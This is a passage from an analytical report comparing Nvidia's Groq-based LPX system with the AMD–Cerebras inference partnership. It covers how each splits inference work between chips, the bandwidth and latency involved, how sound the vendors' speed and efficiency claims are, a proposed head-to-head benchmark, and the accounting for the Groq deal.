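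Nvidia may have paid to remove a rival as well as to get technology. Groq had been an independent competitor, and few of its staff remained after the deal. Patel and colleagues think a formal acquisition would have failed because of Nvidia's market share, but they do not say that Nvidia paid to remove a rival. That motive is an inference, and no public evidence shows how much of the price, if any, reflected it. Groq may not have been much of a threat, since the links between its second-generation chips did not work at the planned speed and the chip never reached the market.

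Feldman drew the opposite lesson about competition. He argued that Nvidia had long benefited from a belief that its GPUs were all anyone needed for AI, and that by paying so much for a different kind of chip, it had destroyed that belief and opened the market to others (Goldman, 2026, *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*). Feldman had an interest in saying this because he was preparing to sell shares in Cerebras, but outside analysts also thought the deal had made the remaining startups more valuable. One analyst, Karl Freund of Cambrian-AI Research, told Goldman that Cerebras was a possible takeover target and that a buyer should not wait until after its share sale. AMD could therefore, at least in principle, have considered buying Cerebras instead of partnering with it.

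### Where the views part

People who accept most of the same facts can still disagree about which company chose better, because they answer five questions differently.

1. Are the machines equivalent? The case for partnering depends on a prefill–decode split being a good substitute for Nvidia's closer integration of GPUs and LPUs.
2. How do they perform? If codesign matters as much as Nvidia says, its system should be measurably faster or more efficient on the same model.
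3. What do they cost? AMD avoided a large payment, but it also has to share the income from the joint service in some way, and Nvidia does not.
4. Who controls them? Nvidia can decide what the next LPU looks like, while AMD depends on Cerebras's plans and on its continued interest.
5. What happens to competition? Nvidia may have absorbed a rival or encouraged several new ones, and AMD's partnership may have strengthened a company that now works with Nvidia too.

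## How each system divides the work between two kinds of chip

In the AMD and Cerebras system, Cerebras's wafers run the whole decode stage and keep both the weights and the KV cache in SRAM. In Nvidia's system, Groq's LPUs keep the feed-forward weights in SRAM, but GPUs still run the attention part of every layer and read the KV cache from HBM. TechRadar's headline uses the phrase "SRAM decode" for both deals, which describes the AMD and Cerebras system well but only part of Nvidia's. Because they divide the work differently, the two systems also send different data between their chips, at very different rates.

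### Prefill on GPUs, decode on wafers

In the service that AMD and Cerebras announced in July, a request goes through three steps:

1. AMD's GPUs process the whole prompt and produce its KV cache.
2. A network carries the cache to Cerebras's wafers, once per request.
3. The wafers generate the answer token by token and extend the cache as they go. The GPUs have no further part in the request and can start on the next prompt.

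Cerebras describes the same sequence for its newer CS-4 system, which receives the "model state" from a separate prefill machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* noted that the companies did not explain in July how they would connect their systems. Amazon uses its own standard network adapter for a similar service that combines Cerebras's machines with Trainium chips.

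Nvidia once planned a prefill–decode split too, but with the special chip handling prefill. That chip was the Rubin CPX, a GPU with cheaper graphics memory, and ordinary Rubin GPUs would have handled decode. Nvidia dropped that plan and turned to Groq's chips.

The wafers have to hold all the weights plus a KV cache for every active user. Kimi K2.6, which the July modelling used, has roughly 500 GB of weights and needs at least a dozen wafers to hold them. How Cerebras can divide a model among wafers depends on the connections between them, which are the weakest part of the design.

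### Why a wafer has so little outside bandwidth

A WSE-3 has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links, which together carry 150 GB/s. It reads its own SRAM about 140,000 times faster than that, and a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU has about six times as much bandwidth to the other GPUs in its rack.

Xie and colleagues explain in their May article that this follows from how TSMC makes the wafer. A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and an ordinary chip fits within one rectangle. For Cerebras, TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid and adds wires across the gaps, where it would normally cut the chips apart. The wires line up only if every rectangle is identical.

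The circuits that send data off a chip are useful only near the edge. TSMC can't print them in the outer rectangles alone, so Cerebras would have to put them in all 84, including the 50 that don't touch the edge. Each high-speed transceiver takes up 1 to 3 square millimetres and would leave a hole in the network that connects the wafer's cores, which data would have to go around.

The CS-4 doubles the outside bandwidth to 300 GB/s, mainly by running the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Cerebras is also working on an optical layer that would cover the wafer and carry data out through its whole surface. It says the layer is for scientific computing and that language models don't need it. The example below suggests this may be true for the prefill–decode split.

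### Cutting the model by layer

GPU systems often split every layer of a model across many chips, but that is impractical with 150 GB/s of bandwidth per wafer. Cerebras instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer holds a few consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next wafer. Cerebras (2026) confirms that it runs Kimi K2.6 this way.

The model has 61 layers, so a dozen wafers would hold five or six each. The activations for one token are 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and sending them takes 0.1 microseconds at full speed. The network's fixed delay is much longer. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts it at 5 microseconds for the CS-3 and 3 for the CS-4. Twelve hops at 5 microseconds add 60 microseconds to each pass through the model, which is tolerable for a system that produces about a thousand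 tokens per second.

All the experts of a layer sit on the same wafer, so the heavy traffic between the layer's router and its experts stays on that wafer. Cerebras says the wafer's internal network has over 200 times the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. Xie, Shan and Chu conclude that spreading one layer's experts over several wafers would be too slow even on the CS-4.

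The main disadvantage of a pipeline is that a token can be on only one wafer at a time. If twelve wafers serve a single user, eleven are idle at any moment. Keeping them all busy takes at least twelve groups of requests in progress at once, and each group needs room for its KV cache in the SRAM, which the weights already nearly fill.

### Sending the cache of a 96,000-token prompt

The split works only if the KV cache reaches the wafers quickly, which is harder now that prompts have become very long. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens.

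Nvidia (2026) lists 61 layers for Kimi K2.6 and a compressed type of attention called multi-head latent attention. In the original Kimi K2, this stores 512 numbers per token in each layer, according to Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, plus 64 that encode the token's position. A copy of the configuration for the intermediate version, K2.5, on Hugging Face also gives 61 layers and 64 position numbers. If K2.6 keeps this design and stores each number in 2 bytes, the cache takes

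61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

or 6.75 GB for 96,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, an older model without this compression, would need more than 31 GB.

Each wafer needs only the cache for its own layers, and all the wafers can receive data at once. With a dozen wafers, the largest share is six layers, or 0.66 GB, which takes 4.4 milliseconds to send. Sending all 6.75 GB through the links of a single wafer would take 45 milliseconds. For recent models, Xie and colleagues also arrive at a transfer time of several milliseconds.

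This assumes that the links run at full speed and that the GPUs can send to all twelve wafers at once. But storing the cache at 8 bits would halve the time, and the GPUs could send the cache for the first layers while still working on the later ones. Even at a quarter of full speed, the transfer would take 18 milliseconds. A 2,000-token answer takes about two seconds at 1,000 tokens per second, so the user would hardly notice the delay.

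The shortage of SRAM is a bigger problem. Twelve wafers hold 528 GB, which leaves 28 GB after the weights. That is enough for four such requests, too few to fill the pipeline. VentureBeat reports that Cerebras uses about 20 systems for Kimi K2.6, which would leave roughly 380 GB, or room for 56 requests. If all 56 ran at 1,000 tokens per second and wrote 2,000-token answers, new caches would arrive at about 190 GB/s, or about 6% of what 20 wafers can receive. The slow links are therefore acceptable for this split, but long prompts and additional users still require more wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs a minimum of about 20 wafers with a one-million-token context and about 40 for 256 simultaneous requests.

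### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward on LPUs

Nvidia's system also processes the prompt on GPUs, but then it splits decode as well. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* and Patel and colleagues, each layer of a mixture-of-experts model goes through the following loop for every new token:

1. A Rubin GPU runs attention, reading the request's KV cache from its HBM, and a router chooses the experts for the token.
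2. In the dispatch step, the network sends the token's activations to the LPUs that hold those experts.
3. The LPUs run the experts with weights from their SRAM.
4. In the combine step, the results return to the original GPU, which merges them and starts the next layer.

Kimi K2.6 has experts in 60 of its 61 layers, so data crosses between the GPUs and LPUs 120 times per token. A 2,000-token answer needs 240,000 crossings if each pass yields one token.

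The amount of data is similar to the single transfer in the other system. Hadidi assumes 8-bit activations on the way out and 16-bit results on the way back, so one token needs about 21 KB per layer, or 1.3 MB for the whole model. That comes to 2.6 GB for the answer, or up to 21 GB if the network carries a separate copy for each of the eight chosen experts. But the data travels in tiny pieces, and the next step has to wait for each one.

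The table compares the two splits for a 96,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer on Kimi K2.6, using the calculations above.

| | AMD and Cerebras | Nvidia with LPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention during decode | Wafers | GPUs |
| Feed-forward part during decode | Wafers | LPUs |
| Location of the KV cache during decode | SRAM | HBM |
| Crossings between GPUs and SRAM-based chips | 1 | 240,000 |
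| Data that crosses | 6.75 GB | 2.6 to 21 GB |
| Effect of an extra 10 microseconds per crossing | 10 microseconds | Up to 2.4 seconds |

In return for all this traffic, Nvidia avoids running short of SRAM for KV caches. StorageReview points out that the number of LPX racks depends only on the model, not the length of the prompt, because the GPUs hold the growing cache. It calculates that Kimi K2.5 has 474 GB of feed-forward weights at 4 bits, more than 98% of the model. Four LPX racks with 128 GB each would just hold them. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* notes that the LP30 doesn't support number formats smaller than 8 bits, so the model may need closer to eight racks.

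The KV cache for one 96,000-token request would fill the SRAM of 14 LPUs, whereas a Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM has room for about 40 such caches. This capacity is the reason to keep attention on the GPUs, since SRAM would otherwise suit it better. Tschand and colleagues show that attention during decode comes close to balancing memory and arithmetic on an SRAM-only chip but never comes close on a GPU. They argue for moving decode attention to SRAM-only chips, as Cerebras already does.

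### Keeping both groups of chips busy

Researchers first used the attention–FFN split for a different purpose, which was to produce more tokens from the same hardware. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a ByteDance system that ran both parts on GPUs. The system collected tokens from many attention GPUs and sent them to a smaller group of expert GPUs, so that each expert could work on a larger batch.

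But in this arrangement, the expert GPUs sit idle while the attention GPUs work, and the attention GPUs then sit idle until they get the results. *MegaScale-Infer* solves this with a "ping-pong pipeline", which divides the users into at least two micro-batches. While the expert GPUs process one micro-batch, the attention GPUs work on another, and then they swap. Nvidia's system uses the same technique.

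Hadidi gives a formula for the time that one pass takes in a model with L identical layers and M micro-batches:

time per pass = L × max(M × longest step, attention + dispatch + FFN + combine)

Suppose attention takes the GPUs 3 microseconds per layer and the other three steps take 1 microsecond each. A micro-batch then needs 6 microseconds per layer. With only one micro-batch, the GPUs are idle half the time. With two, the GPUs are always busy and the system produces twice as many tokens. A pass through 60 layers takes 360 microseconds in both cases, so no user gets a faster answer.

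If a slower network made dispatch and combine take 3 microseconds each, every layer would take 10 microseconds, and two micro-batches would keep the GPUs busy only 60% of the time. A third micro-batch would raise that to 90%, but its KV caches would also need memory. In either case, micro-batches can't shorten each token's round trip. Since customers would buy LPUs mainly for speed, the connection delay matters even when the chips are fully occupied.

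### Whether the attention–FFN split pays off

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements so far in *FastAFD*. They built an inference system for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack and compared the attention–FFN split with a carefully tuned conventional setup, in which every GPU runs attention and holds some of the experts. Both versions used only GPUs. The split produced 0.99 to 1.17 times as many tokens per GPU as the conventional setup, depending on the model and prompt length.

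They explain the result as the product of three factors. Attention GPUs have room for more users because they hold no expert weights, and the pipeline hides the time that the experts take. The third factor lowers the average output per GPU, because the GPUs that run experts hold no KV caches and serve no users themselves. In the best case, Qwen3 with 16,000-token prompts, each attention GPU produced 1.28 times as many tokens as a GPU in the conventional setup. One GPU in twelve was running experts, so the gain averaged across all GPUs was 1.17 times.

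Moving the experts to LPUs would free those GPUs. Fu and colleagues calculate an ideal speedup of up to 2.48 times if the feed-forward part took no time and the system also used speculative decoding. The figure counts only GPUs, so it doesn't measure total cost. It also ignores the delay in reaching the LPUs, which would be hard to eliminate.

Hadidi is more sceptical. In a model of future systems with a fixed power budget, the attention–FFN split showed no reliable advantage over the prefill–decode split alone. The largest lead, 8.1%, came about because the configuration happened to leave room for one more prefill unit. Hadidi has worked for d-Matrix, which makes a competing type of inference chip, but wrote the paper independently.

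These results don't settle the question for Nvidia's product. The main comparison required only 20 tokens per second per user, far below the speeds for which customers would buy LPUs. Its power budget of 128 kilowatts was also too small to run enough Groq-type chips to hold all of these models' feed-forward weights, so the LPUs dropped out of the comparison. Both papers suggest that the split alone helps little on GPUs, so if Nvidia's system has a large advantage, most of it has to come from the LPUs' speed.

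### How the links compare

Each LP30 has 96 links that together carry about 9.6 terabits per second (1.2 TB/s) in each direction. That is eight times the external bandwidth of a WSE-3, though the LP30 has roughly one fiftieth of the area. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the LP30 is well suited to Nvidia's split of the work.

The comparison is too favourable to the LP30, however, because most of its links lead to other LPUs. Patel and colleagues count 60 links to chips in the same tray, 30 to other trays and four to other racks. Only one link of 100 gigabits per second leads towards the GPUs, through an auxiliary chip that converts Groq's signals to Ethernet. They describe a tray with 16 LPUs, but the production version has eight, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, so the numbers may have changed.

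If each LPU still has one such link, a rack of 256 can exchange 3.2 TB/s with the GPUs in each direction. A dozen CS-3 systems can receive 1.8 TB/s. The bandwidth between the two kinds of chip is therefore much more similar in the two systems than the figures for individual chips suggest.

That bandwidth is probably sufficient in both cases. Serving 100 users at 1,000 tokens per second each would require about 130 GB/s between Nvidia's GPUs and LPUs, or 1 TB/s with a separate copy for every expert. In Hadidi's model, links faster than 11 to 16 GB/s per attention chip also brought little benefit for most of the language models, though that was at much lower speeds per user.

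Delay is harder to deal with. At 2 microseconds per crossing, 120 crossings take 240 microseconds, which would limit the system to about 4,200 passes per second even if the chips computed instantly. At 5 microseconds, the limit falls to about 1,700. Nvidia says the LPX's connections to its GPU racks "reduce latency to near zero", but gives no figure there. Sending data through a converter chip and an Ethernet switch makes near-zero latency difficult to achieve, and a direct connection would help.

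### LPUs as a source of draft tokens

Nvidia also offers the LPX for speculative decoding. In this setup, the LPUs run the entire small model that guesses the tokens, including its attention, and the GPUs run the entire large model that checks them. According to StorageReview, SRAM is a good fit because the large model waits for the guesses, so they have to come quickly.

A draft model and its KV cache can take up tens of gigabytes, according to Patel and colleagues, so some of the data may have to go into the ordinary DRAM on the LPX trays. But the connection is much less demanding than in the attention–FFN split. The LPUs send a few proposed tokens and receive the result of the check once per pass, instead of exchanging activations 120 times.

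This is another meaning of "SRAM decode", since the large model never runs on the SRAM-based chips. Speculative decoding can also make the attention–FFN split more useful. When the large model checks four tokens together, it reads the KV cache once but does four times as much expert work. In measurements by Fu and colleagues, the best ratio for Qwen3 with 16,000-token prompts fell from eleven attention nodes per expert node to five. Systems that use both techniques would therefore need a larger share of chips for the experts, which LPUs run well.

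### Which split suits two separate companies

AMD and Cerebras need to agree on how to format and deliver the KV cache. The format has to specify how many bits each number uses, how the numbers are arranged and which layers go to which wafer. They also have to decide what happens when a user continues a conversation, since the GPUs then need the cache for the previous answer. The wafers could send back that cache, which is only 0.14 GB for a 2,000-token answer, or the GPUs could compute it again.

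Apart from that, each company can change its own chips and software without much effect on the other. The best evidence is that Cerebras has announced similar arrangements with both AMD and Amazon, whose chips and networks differ considerably. An occasional delay of a few milliseconds also does little harm, because it affects each request only once.

The attention–FFN split requires much closer coordination, because both groups of chips take part in every layer and a small delay in either group holds up the token. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, designed its Step-3 model around the split, according to Fu and colleagues. It also wrote its own communication software so that moving data would not take up computing units on the GPUs.

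Fu and colleagues found similar problems in a rack that used only Nvidia chips. When they turned off the software that prepares each step in advance, every pass took 14 milliseconds longer and throughput fell by 32%. Combining the separate expert operations into one program halved the time per pass for Qwen3. Two companies could make such changes together, but they would need access to each other's low-level software and have to test almost every update jointly.

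One company doesn't have to own both chips. ByteDance developed its system on GPUs it had not designed, and Hadidi reports that the company runs the attention–FFN split on nearly 10,000 of them. Nvidia describes the LPX as "co-designed" with its Rubin racks, though it had no part in designing the LP30. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 can support this split with other companies' processors. At 3 microseconds per crossing, 120 crossings would take 360 microseconds, which still allows more than 2,000 passes per second if the computation is fast enough.

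Ownership thus helps with Nvidia's split but isn't technically required. It would help AMD and Cerebras much less, because their simpler split requires the companies to coordinate only one transfer per request.

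## What the published speed and efficiency figures show

AMD and Cerebras claim up to five times as many tokens per second per watt for their joint system. This measures energy efficiency, since one token per second per watt equals one token per joule. Nvidia's best-known measured result is a speed of about 3,400 tokens per second for one user. Its main efficiency claim, up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, is a projection. The companies also used different models and baselines, and those differences matter more here than the size of the numbers.

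### How AMD and Cerebras arrived at five times

AMD explains the figure in a footnote to the July announcement. Its performance lab and Cerebras modelled a Helios rack working with Cerebras's wafers and compared it with wafers alone, with both running the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6. They compared the systems at "a comparable interactivity point", meaning users of both would receive tokens at about the same speed. Cerebras was still only planning to install Helios racks at the time, though TechRadar called this internal testing. The footnote doesn't give the number of wafers and GPUs, the length of the prompts and answers, or the speed per user.

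Wafers alone are a weak baseline for a model of this size. TechRadar estimates the weights at roughly 500 GB, which is a trillion parameters at exactly 4 bits each. The real file is probably larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for small groups of weights. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, use 4.25 bits per weight in their calculation for one common format. A format with a 16-bit factor for every 32 weights would need 4.5 bits. With 44 GB per wafer and 31,104 GB in a Helios rack, that gives:

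| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Wafers needed | SRAM left for KV caches | Copies that fit in one Helios rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 12 | 28 GB | 62 |
| 4.25 | 531 GB | 13 | 41 GB | 58 |
| 4.5 | 563 GB | 13 | 9 GB | 55 |

A request with a 96,000-token prompt needs about 6.75 GB of cache, so the smallest possible system could serve one to six such requests at once, too few to keep all its wafers busy. Xie and colleagues report that each wafer uses 25 kilowatts, so thirteen wafers use 325 kilowatts even when they serve few users.

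The joint system still needs those wafers for decode, but it doesn't use them to process prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Wafers are not especially good at that. Xie and colleagues put a whole wafer at 15.6 petaflops and a single Rubin GPU at 35, using a small fraction of the wafer's power. The GPU figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the wafer's is for 16-bit, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still very large per watt. AMD's MI455X is in the same class as Rubin.

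The modelling therefore compares wafers that do every job with wafers that leave their least efficient job to GPUs. This helps Cerebras decide whether to buy GPUs, but it is less useful to a customer who could use Helios alone.

### What a fivefold gain requires

Suppose that prefill accounts for a share f of the energy in the wafer-only system, and that GPUs can do the same prefill with a fraction g of the energy the wafers needed. If decode uses as much energy as before, then

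gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f × g)

Even if prefill on GPUs used no energy, a fivefold gain would require the wafers to have been spending 80% of their energy on prompts. If the GPUs need a tenth of the energy the wafers need for prefill, that share rises to 89%. If they need a fifth, it rises to 100%, so this explanation works only if the GPUs are more than five times as efficient as the wafers at prefill.

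For long prompts, it is plausible that processing input tokens takes 80% or more of the wafers' time. A wafer reads its SRAM fast enough to keep its arithmetic units supplied even when it serves one user, so in theory input and output tokens each take about the same amount of wafer time. Four input tokens per output token would then bring the input share to 80%. In practice, an output token takes more wafer time because the wafers spend much of the decode stage waiting. If it takes ten times as much, an 80% share requires 40 input tokens per output token. A 96,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer has 48.

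However, coding agents resend mostly the same text at every step, and a system that has kept the KV cache only needs to process the new part, which could greatly reduce the share of prefill. The gain would also be much smaller for short prompts. If prefill takes half of the energy, even GPUs that used no energy could only double the efficiency. James Wang of Cerebras, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), wrote in March that splitting the stages is ideal for "large, stable workloads", and that most customers have a mix of workloads with different ratios of prefill to decode.

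Decode may also have become more efficient. When a long prompt arrives at a system that runs prompt processing and decode on the same machines, answers in progress have to wait. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) gives the example of a service with a typical delay of 500 milliseconds, in which the slowest 5% of requests take 3 seconds or more. To guarantee a certain speed, an operator has to leave some capacity unused to absorb these interruptions. Wafers that no longer process prompts can serve more users at the same speed, and the SRAM that held unfinished prompts becomes available for those users' caches.

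In that March article, four months before the AMD announcement, Cerebras expected the same fivefold increase in token throughput with Amazon's Trainium chips doing the prefill. The formula suggests that the choice of chip might make little difference, because once g is small, the gain depends almost entirely on how much of the wafers' energy went to prompts. Most of the improvement probably comes from moving prefill off the wafers, which any efficient prefill chip would allow. AMD's GPUs may still be better than Trainium for prefill, but the fivefold figure is not evidence of that.

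### The measurement from November

Cerebras has since reported measurements from live GPT-OSS-120B traffic. According to Talpade, AMD Instinct GPUs and CS-3 systems together produced five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 systems alone, with no loss of speed for users.

The result weakens TechRadar's objection that Kimi K2.6 is close to the worst case for wafers alone. At 4.25 bits per weight, GPT-OSS-120B takes up 64 GB and fits on two wafers, with 24 GB left over. Even at 16 bits, it would fit on six. If model size were the main reason for the fivefold gain, the gain should have been much smaller here. Prompt and answer lengths probably matter more, but Cerebras published neither.

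This is still Cerebras's measurement of its own product. Cerebras reports the results only relative to the old arrangement, so readers can't work out how many tokens it gets from a megawatt. It also doesn't specify whether throughput includes input tokens, or whether the power figure is a meter reading or the machines' rated consumption. Demand may also have changed. If customers sent the same number of requests before and after the change, Cerebras must have served them with a fifth of the power. If they sent more, part of the gain could have come from filling machines that had been partly idle.

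The CS-3, the baseline for this comparison, also has a successor, the CS-4. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports Cerebras's claim that the new system delivers ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt. If the CS-4 achieved this on its own, it would be twice as efficient as the combination of CS-3s and GPUs. This seems unlikely, since the CS-4 uses the same wafer design at a higher clock speed, and running a chip faster usually makes it less efficient. The tenfold figure may already include the benefit of separate prefill machines, in which case multiplying it by five would count that benefit twice.

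### Nvidia's speed record on Gemma 4

The strongest evidence for Nvidia's LPX comes from Artificial Analysis, which tested it in August on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000. The LPX was no slower with the longer prompt, which is impressive because the model has to take ten times as much earlier text into account.

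An outside firm made the measurement, but on a system that Nvidia had set up in its own data centre. Nvidia doesn't give the system's power consumption or the number of users it could serve at this speed. In its press release, Nvidia (2026) calls the result the fastest ever recorded for the model and claims four times the responsiveness of "the nearest alternative platform". That would put the alternative at about 850 tokens per second. Nvidia doesn't name the platform, which could be Cerebras, another SRAM-based chip or an ordinary GPU service.

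The benchmark probably didn't use the attention–FFN split that Nvidia promotes for very large models. At 8 bits per weight, Gemma 4 takes up 31 GB, which fits in the 128 GB of SRAM in one LPX rack. Nvidia attributes the speed to dividing both the weights and the KV cache among the LPUs, and says this speeds up attention in particular. That suggests the LPUs ran the whole decode stage. Nvidia also says the LPX can be used for an ordinary prefill–decode split, in which Rubin GPUs hand over the KV cache once per turn. In this test, the LPUs seem to have done the same job that Cerebras's wafers do for AMD.

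The Gemma result shows that Groq's chips are very fast when everything fits in one rack. It gives little indication of their speed on a trillion-parameter model, which would take up at least four racks and make the LPUs wait for GPUs about 60 times per token.

Nvidia itself also ran a coding benchmark called SPEED-Bench. The median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,520. LPUs follow a schedule that Nvidia's software fixes in advance, so the time for each pass through the model should hardly vary with the type of text. Speculative decoding most likely explains the difference between the two benchmarks, because it works better when the text is easy to predict, as code often is. If so, the speed buyers get will depend on what they ask the model to write.

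In an independent test in May, Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 on wafers alone, according to Cerebras. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of final output took 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the service run by Kimi's developer. At 981 tokens per second, the final 500 tokens take about half a second. The other five seconds went to prompt processing (prefill) and the model's reasoning. Cerebras doesn't give separate times for them, so the result doesn't show how much prefill slowed the wafers down.

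Cerebras's 981 on Kimi and Nvidia's 3,382 on Gemma are not directly comparable, because Kimi is more than 30 times as large in total. The same firm measured both with 10,000-token inputs, and the models use almost the same number of parameters per token, 32 billion in Kimi and 31 billion in Gemma. But Cerebras had to spread Kimi over many wafers, while Nvidia could keep Gemma close together in one rack. Nvidia's advantage might disappear on Kimi, and Cerebras would probably be faster on Gemma than on Kimi.

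### Nvidia's 35-fold efficiency claim

Nvidia (2026) first made its main efficiency claim when it presented the LPX in March. It said the LPX and Vera Rubin together would deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but it did not name the baseline. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* gives the baseline as Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, and Tech Jack Solutions' *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Launches* specifies the GB200 NVL72 rack.

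Nvidia labels the figure "projected performance subject to change" on its product page. The projection covers several levels of service. The slower ones use existing models such as Kimi K2.5, and the fastest use a 2-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of stored context. Nvidia used a version of GPT-OSS-120B enlarged to 2 trillion parameters for a similar projection in August. Outsiders can't easily check results for such a model.

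Part of the 35-fold gain comes from newer GPUs rather than Groq's technology. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin without LPUs delivers up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt when running Kimi K2. Another Nvidia post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports a measured 30-fold gain on coding agents for Vera Rubin NVL72 over the GB300, an improved Blackwell rack. The LPUs' contribution can't be found by dividing 35 by either figure, because the workloads differ. The first division would give a factor of 3.5 and the second about 1.2.

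Ibarra and colleagues explain how such large multiples arise, using a result from the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave found that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack running DeepSeek R1, but its GB200 results dated from 2025, before a year of software improvements. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300. Rubin's advantage was about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second per user, about fourfold at 200 and 5.4-fold at 300. The GB300 could not run the model at 350.

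The last step matters most for the LPX. As a system approaches its maximum speed, it can serve fewer users, and its throughput per megawatt falls towards zero. A faster system then looks many times more efficient, and the multiple grows without limit as the chosen speed nears the slower system's maximum. Nvidia designed the LPX for speeds that Blackwell can barely reach. Its claim may well be correct at such a speed, but it mostly means that Blackwell is poorly suited to running that fast. AMD and Cerebras didn't publish the speed they chose, so the same effect could have enlarged their figure.

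### Why the figures can't be compared

The table lists the main results from both sides.

| Result | Source of the figure | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt | Modelling by AMD and Cerebras | Kimi K2.6 | Wafers alone |
| 5 times the throughput per megawatt | Measurement by Cerebras | GPT-OSS-120B | CS-3 systems alone |
| 981 tokens per second | Measurement by Artificial Analysis | Kimi K2.6 | Other providers |
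| 3,431 tokens per second | Measurement by Artificial Analysis | Gemma 4 31B | Unnamed platform |
| Up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt | Projection by Nvidia | Several, up to 2 trillion parameters | Blackwell |

Each efficiency result is a multiple of a different baseline, and nobody has published those baselines in tokens per joule on a common workload. Five times the output of Cerebras's wafers alone could still be less than Nvidia's system produces if the wafers were very inefficient, or far more if they were already competitive.

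The speed results don't show efficiency, because a system can deliver the same speed to each user at almost any efficiency. If Cerebras used 20 wafers at 25 kilowatts each for its Kimi test, serving a single user at 981 tokens per second would have produced about 2,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Serving 56 users at that speed, roughly the number of long requests that would fit in the wafers' spare memory, would have produced about 110,000.

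The results for Cerebras on Kimi and for the LPX on Gemma also don't show how well the chips work together with GPUs, which is the main feature of each deal. Cerebras ran Kimi without AMD's GPUs, and the LPX apparently ran Gemma without sharing the layers with Rubin. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* reports a further claim from AMD's July event, that the joint system is ten times as fast as systems with only GPUs. This figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it is a projection too. There is no known independent benchmark of the AMD and Cerebras system, or of LPUs and Rubin GPUs working together on a trillion-parameter model.

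### A test that would compare them

A useful test would run the same trillion-parameter model on both systems. Kimi K2.6 is the obvious choice, since AMD and Cerebras used it in their modelling and Nvidia used the previous version in its projection. The test would also need to check that both systems give equally accurate answers, because lower numerical precision can make either look faster.

Both systems should then receive the same recorded requests from coding agents, including follow-up requests that reuse earlier text. The roughly 432,000 requests that Xie and colleagues collected would be suitable. Each operator could choose its own mix of chips within a fixed power limit, such as one megawatt. The tester would increase the number of simultaneous users step by step and record the total output, the speed for a typical user and for the slowest 5%, and the wait for the first token. Publishing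 the whole curve would prevent either company from reporting only a speed at which its rival performs poorly.

A comparison would need particularly careful rules for counting power. Ibarra and colleagues note that CoreWeave divided output tokens by the power of all its GPUs, while their own benchmark, InferenceX, normally counts only the GPUs that run decode. InferenceX's rule would exclude AMD's GPUs but include Nvidia's, because Nvidia's run attention during decode. The fair solution is to measure the power of the whole installation, including cooling. Xie and colleagues report that the CS-3 needs water at about 21°C, which Cerebras's Oklahoma site produces with large chillers, whereas Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C and can often do without chillers.

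The tester should also run Helios, Vera Rubin and the wafers on their own to find out how much each combination adds. Cerebras expected a fivefold gain with either AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips handling prefill. Replacing the GPUs with Trainium chips would show whether AMD's hardware makes a difference to the joint system.

InferenceX could host such a test. In July, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had promised to submit Rubin results by the end of the third quarter and that AMD had committed to doing the same for the MI455X. Both commitments cover only GPU racks, so the submissions would provide two of the baselines but no results for either combined system.

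## What each route costs and what it can earn

Nvidia recorded the Groq deal at about $17 billion in its accounts, less than the reported $20 billion. AMD paid no purchase price for its partnership, but it gets only part of the revenue. Whether Nvidia's spending pays off depends on how much extra hardware it sells, which in turn depends on how much customers will pay for fast tokens.

### What Nvidia recorded for Groq

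Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the deal closed and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which draws on Nvidia's annual report. The $4.0 billion includes imputed interest, the part of a delayed payment that accountants treat as interest because money paid later is worth less. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion of developed technology from the deal.

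These figures are consistent with Nvidia's later quarterly report, to July 26 (Nvidia, 2026), which lists a debt of $3.92 billion for the Groq licence at the end of January. Nvidia paid $2.94 billion of this over the next six months and still owed $986 million in July. The $13.0 billion and the January debt add up to $16.9 billion, which equals the sum of the goodwill and the technology.

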